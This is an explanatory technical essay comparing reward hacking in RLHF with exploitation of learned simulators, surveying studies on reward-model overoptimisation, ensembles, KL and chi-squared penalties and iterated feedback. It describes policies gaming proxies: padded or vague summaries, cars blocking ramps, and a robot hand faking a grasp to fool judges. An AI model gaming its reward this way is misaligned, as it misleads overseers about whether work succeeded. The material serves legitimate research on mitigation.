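The two problems are largely the same. In both, a policy optimises against a learned model and gains from its errors, and many of the remedies are the same. The main difference is that acting in the real environment can reveal errors in predicting events, but often not errors about what people want.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the intended one. A policy's return depends on what the policy does and on how much each action is worth:

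J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R is the reward and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A faulty simulator gets F wrong, while a faulty reward model gets R wrong. In the earlier maze, the simulator counts arrivals at the goal that never happen. Suppose instead that the agent knows where every wall is, but its reward model mistakes a picture of the goal for the goal. The agent then walks to the picture and collects the proxy reward exactly as predicted.

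### Learning a reward from preferences

Many goals, such as giving helpful answers, are hard to write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, then converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, using the same formula that RENEW uses for judgements about realism. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88 per cent. The language model is the policy, and training adjusts it to produce answers with high scores.

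The reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote, just as a simulator learns from states that earlier policies visited. As the policy improves, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Asking people to rate answers throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

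With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Kurutach and colleagues saw imagined and real returns separate in a similar way on Swimmer. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, which is larger the more their answers differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score roughly followed

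best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and is back to zero when d is 4. The team chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler.

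The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score of an answer is its proxy score multiplied by

Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)).

This correction reduced an estimate of 3 to 0.6 in the earlier example of an unfamiliar plan. Alone, it would leave the true score lower than the proxy score, but the true score would never fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the policy leaving the training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Model exploitation has the same two causes: selection among noisy estimates and larger errors away from the data.

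*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the formula's logarithm may have no special significance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. They prove that in a simplified model, where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

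σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. More data also adds little. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40 per cent.

In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best gold score closely followed a straight line in √log M. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and have not yet tested the law with human judges or with a policy in training.

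### Ensembles of reward models

As with simulators, one response is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1.5 with all five models, while a flawed answer scores 1 with four of them and 6 with the fifth. The flawed answer wins if the designer ranks answers by their mean score, 2 to 1.5. It loses if the designer uses the lowest score, 1 to 1.5, or the mean minus half the variance, 0 to 1.5. But if all five models give the flawed answer a 6, it wins under all three rules.

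Coste and colleagues again used a gold model as the truth, and in some tests they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score didn't decline under the two cautious rules. It did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy, much as averaging failed to protect the policies of Kurutach and colleagues. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

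Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. Reward models usually start from a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The researchers repeated this pretraining five times with different random seeds, so they could build ensembles whose members had no common starting network. On a summarisation task, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n answer above the original policy's answer. The rate was 85.3 per cent with a single model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90 per cent with one whose members didn't.

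Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. About 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data used a list format, but around half of the policy's answers did after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the members scored these habits highly, so checking for disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to regions far from the data where every model extrapolates in the same wrong way. The five networks that would all predict a passage through the maze wall also share an error that disagreement would not reveal.

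The judge in such experiments can also share the ensemble's errors. The larger reward model used as the judge had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble. Using a separate language model as the judge revealed more reward hacking.

Pretraining may also be a problem for ensembles in robotics. Video simulators such as WoVR's start from a pretrained generator, and an ensemble of copies of one generator would probably share many errors. Some designers accept this to save computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single reward model with three output heads reached about the same gold score as three full models. That result doesn't show whether disagreement between the heads reliably measures error, and Singh found that it didn't in a robot simulator.

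### Staying close to the starting policy

The standard protection in RLHF is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For an answer y to a prompt x, the policy receives

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β here sets the size of the penalty. On average, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Like MOPO's penalty, it discourages the policy from going where the learned model is likely to be wrong. But MOPO penalizes uncertainty wherever it occurs, whereas the KL penalty applies to any change in behaviour, including changes that the reward model judges correctly.

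This makes the penalty crude. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at a given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation with a single reward model, which noticeably lowered performance. With a cautious ensemble of reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

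In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a theory of when such penalties work. They call a reward function a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, high average speed normally goes with short journeys. A policy trained to maximise speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

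Let r be the correlation. Measure the proxy gain G and the true gain in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r)[G − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² divergence compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state and take each action there. It is 0 if they behave identically and grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely did. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 0.38. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.38, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

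Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training penalty and compared it with the usual KL penalty on actions. The table gives true returns (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
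| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The glucose task shows why it helps to compare visits and not just actions. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the policy learned to give slightly less at each step. Each action was close to what the base policy would have done, but the effects accumulated until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. The results somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because the researchers report the best setting of each one according to the true reward, which a designer normally can't see. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the best temperature for Doom in a similar way.

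Laidlaw and colleagues consider the resemblance between their work and offline reinforcement learning superficial, because offline methods have to deal with missing data, while theirs deal with a wrong reward. This distinction is clear for a reward written by hand, such as average speed, but much weaker for a learned reward model, whose errors also come largely from missing data.

Pessimism carries over as well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, much as RAMBO trains against the worst simulator that fits the data. In the example with a χ² of 4, its guarantee is slightly stronger, 0.41 instead of 0.38. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward where the base policy never goes, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad and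 the policy has to stay away, as it does from MOReL's HALT state. The method had better worst-case returns than the χ² penalty in five environments. That is unsurprising because it optimises worst-case return, but Liu and colleagues also report higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations.

Shortening the horizon until only the immediate reward counts makes a simulator's errors irrelevant, but a reward model's errors still matter. A chatbot that answers a single prompt faces a one-step problem, and the experiments above show that it can still hack its reward.

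### Collecting fresh judgements

Just as designers can retrain a simulator on the new policy's data, they can retrain a reward model on people's comparisons of the new policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times, using a gold model instead of people to compare the answers. The reward models became more accurate and overoptimisation decreased, but most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

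Training each reward model on the data from every round worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even though the reward model had improved. WoVR's retraining had a similar benefit for robot policies, but WoVR tried only one extra round, so it's unclear whether the gains would level off in the same way.

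### Can one problem be rewritten as the other?

Every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves. The paper calls a proxy reward hackable if, like an exploitable simulator, it reverses the true order of some pair of policies. Suppose π is really better than π′, but the simulator ranks π′ higher. Keep the real environment and define a new reward function

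R′(s, a) = F′(s, a) − F(s, a),

where F and F′ are the discounted counts of how often π and π′ take each action in reality. In the maze, R′ pays the agent for pushing against the wall and charges it for following the real route. Under R′, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by

Σ (F′(s, a) − F(s, a))²,

which is positive because the two policies behave differently. The original reward still favours π, so R′ is a hackable proxy for it.

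The construction has limited practical use because writing down R′ requires knowing which two policies are misranked and how both behave in reality. A designer who knew that would already have found the problem. R′ is also only guaranteed to reproduce this one reversal, not the simulator's whole ranking.

The reverse doesn't hold. For example, an agent might have a green button and a red one. In every state, the true reward is 1 for pressing green and 0 for pressing red, while the proxy reward is 0 for green and 1 for red. "Always green" is the better policy, but the proxy ranks "always red" above it. No simulator error could cause this reversal, because under the true reward "always green" earns 1 at every step and "always red" earns 0, even if the simulator predicts the wrong next state.

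Another difference appears when the designer is choosing from a finite list of policies, such as ten controllers. For rewards, there is always an imperfect proxy that never reverses the ranking of two policies, except in degenerate lists where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. If the designer gradually changes the true reward into its negative, every comparison between two policies with different returns must pass through a tie before it flips. At the first tie, the changed reward wrongly treats one pair as equal but hasn't reversed any. Finding this proxy would require knowing the true reward, so the theorem shows that the proxy exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it.

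The argument fails for simulators because they predict probabilities, which can't be negative, and because returns don't change in proportion to those probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with two states and a different correct action in each. One policy is always right, one is always wrong, and one takes the same action everywhere and so is right in only one state. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, every possible simulator ranks the three policies in the correct order, so no simulator ranks them imperfectly but safely.

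This example shows that the guarantee for rewards has no exact equivalent for simulators. It doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that exploitation persists even in finite sets, because no simulator in the example could be exploited.

### Who can check the answer?

When a simulator predicts a passage through a wall, the agent's failure to get through shows that the prediction was wrong. An agent that hacks its reward model gets the score it expected and usually can't observe the intended reward, so nothing in its experience reveals the mistake.

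People can supply the missing signal, but it is only as good as their judgement. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so, because its judges preferred what looked like success. More judgements of the same kind would strengthen the error, because the reward model would get better at predicting those preferences.

Most of the experiments described above leave this difficulty out. When a gold model defines the true reward, researchers can look it up for any answer, and fresh labels are always correct unless the researchers add noise. This makes reward hacking resemble model exploitation more closely than it does in practice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture the gap between what people choose and what they want. Wolf and colleagues' encouraging results from repeated feedback have the same limitation.

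The difference narrows when real trials are too dangerous, as they often are in hospitals. The true outcome is observable in principle, but the designer can't safely observe it and has to rely on pessimism, as with an unknown reward.

The difference also narrows when the true reward is easy to measure. In the traffic example, the true reward is total journey time. A trial on a real road would soon show that cars were stuck on the ramps, so this kind of reward hacking can be corrected as readily as a mistaken prediction about a wall.

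Robot policies trained in video generators can face both problems at once, because they may benefit from errors in the generator or in the success classifier. In LIBERO, the physics program tracks every object's position, so a test there exposes either error. On a physical robot, if the same classifier judges the result from camera images, a policy that has learned to make failures look like successes could pass the real test too.
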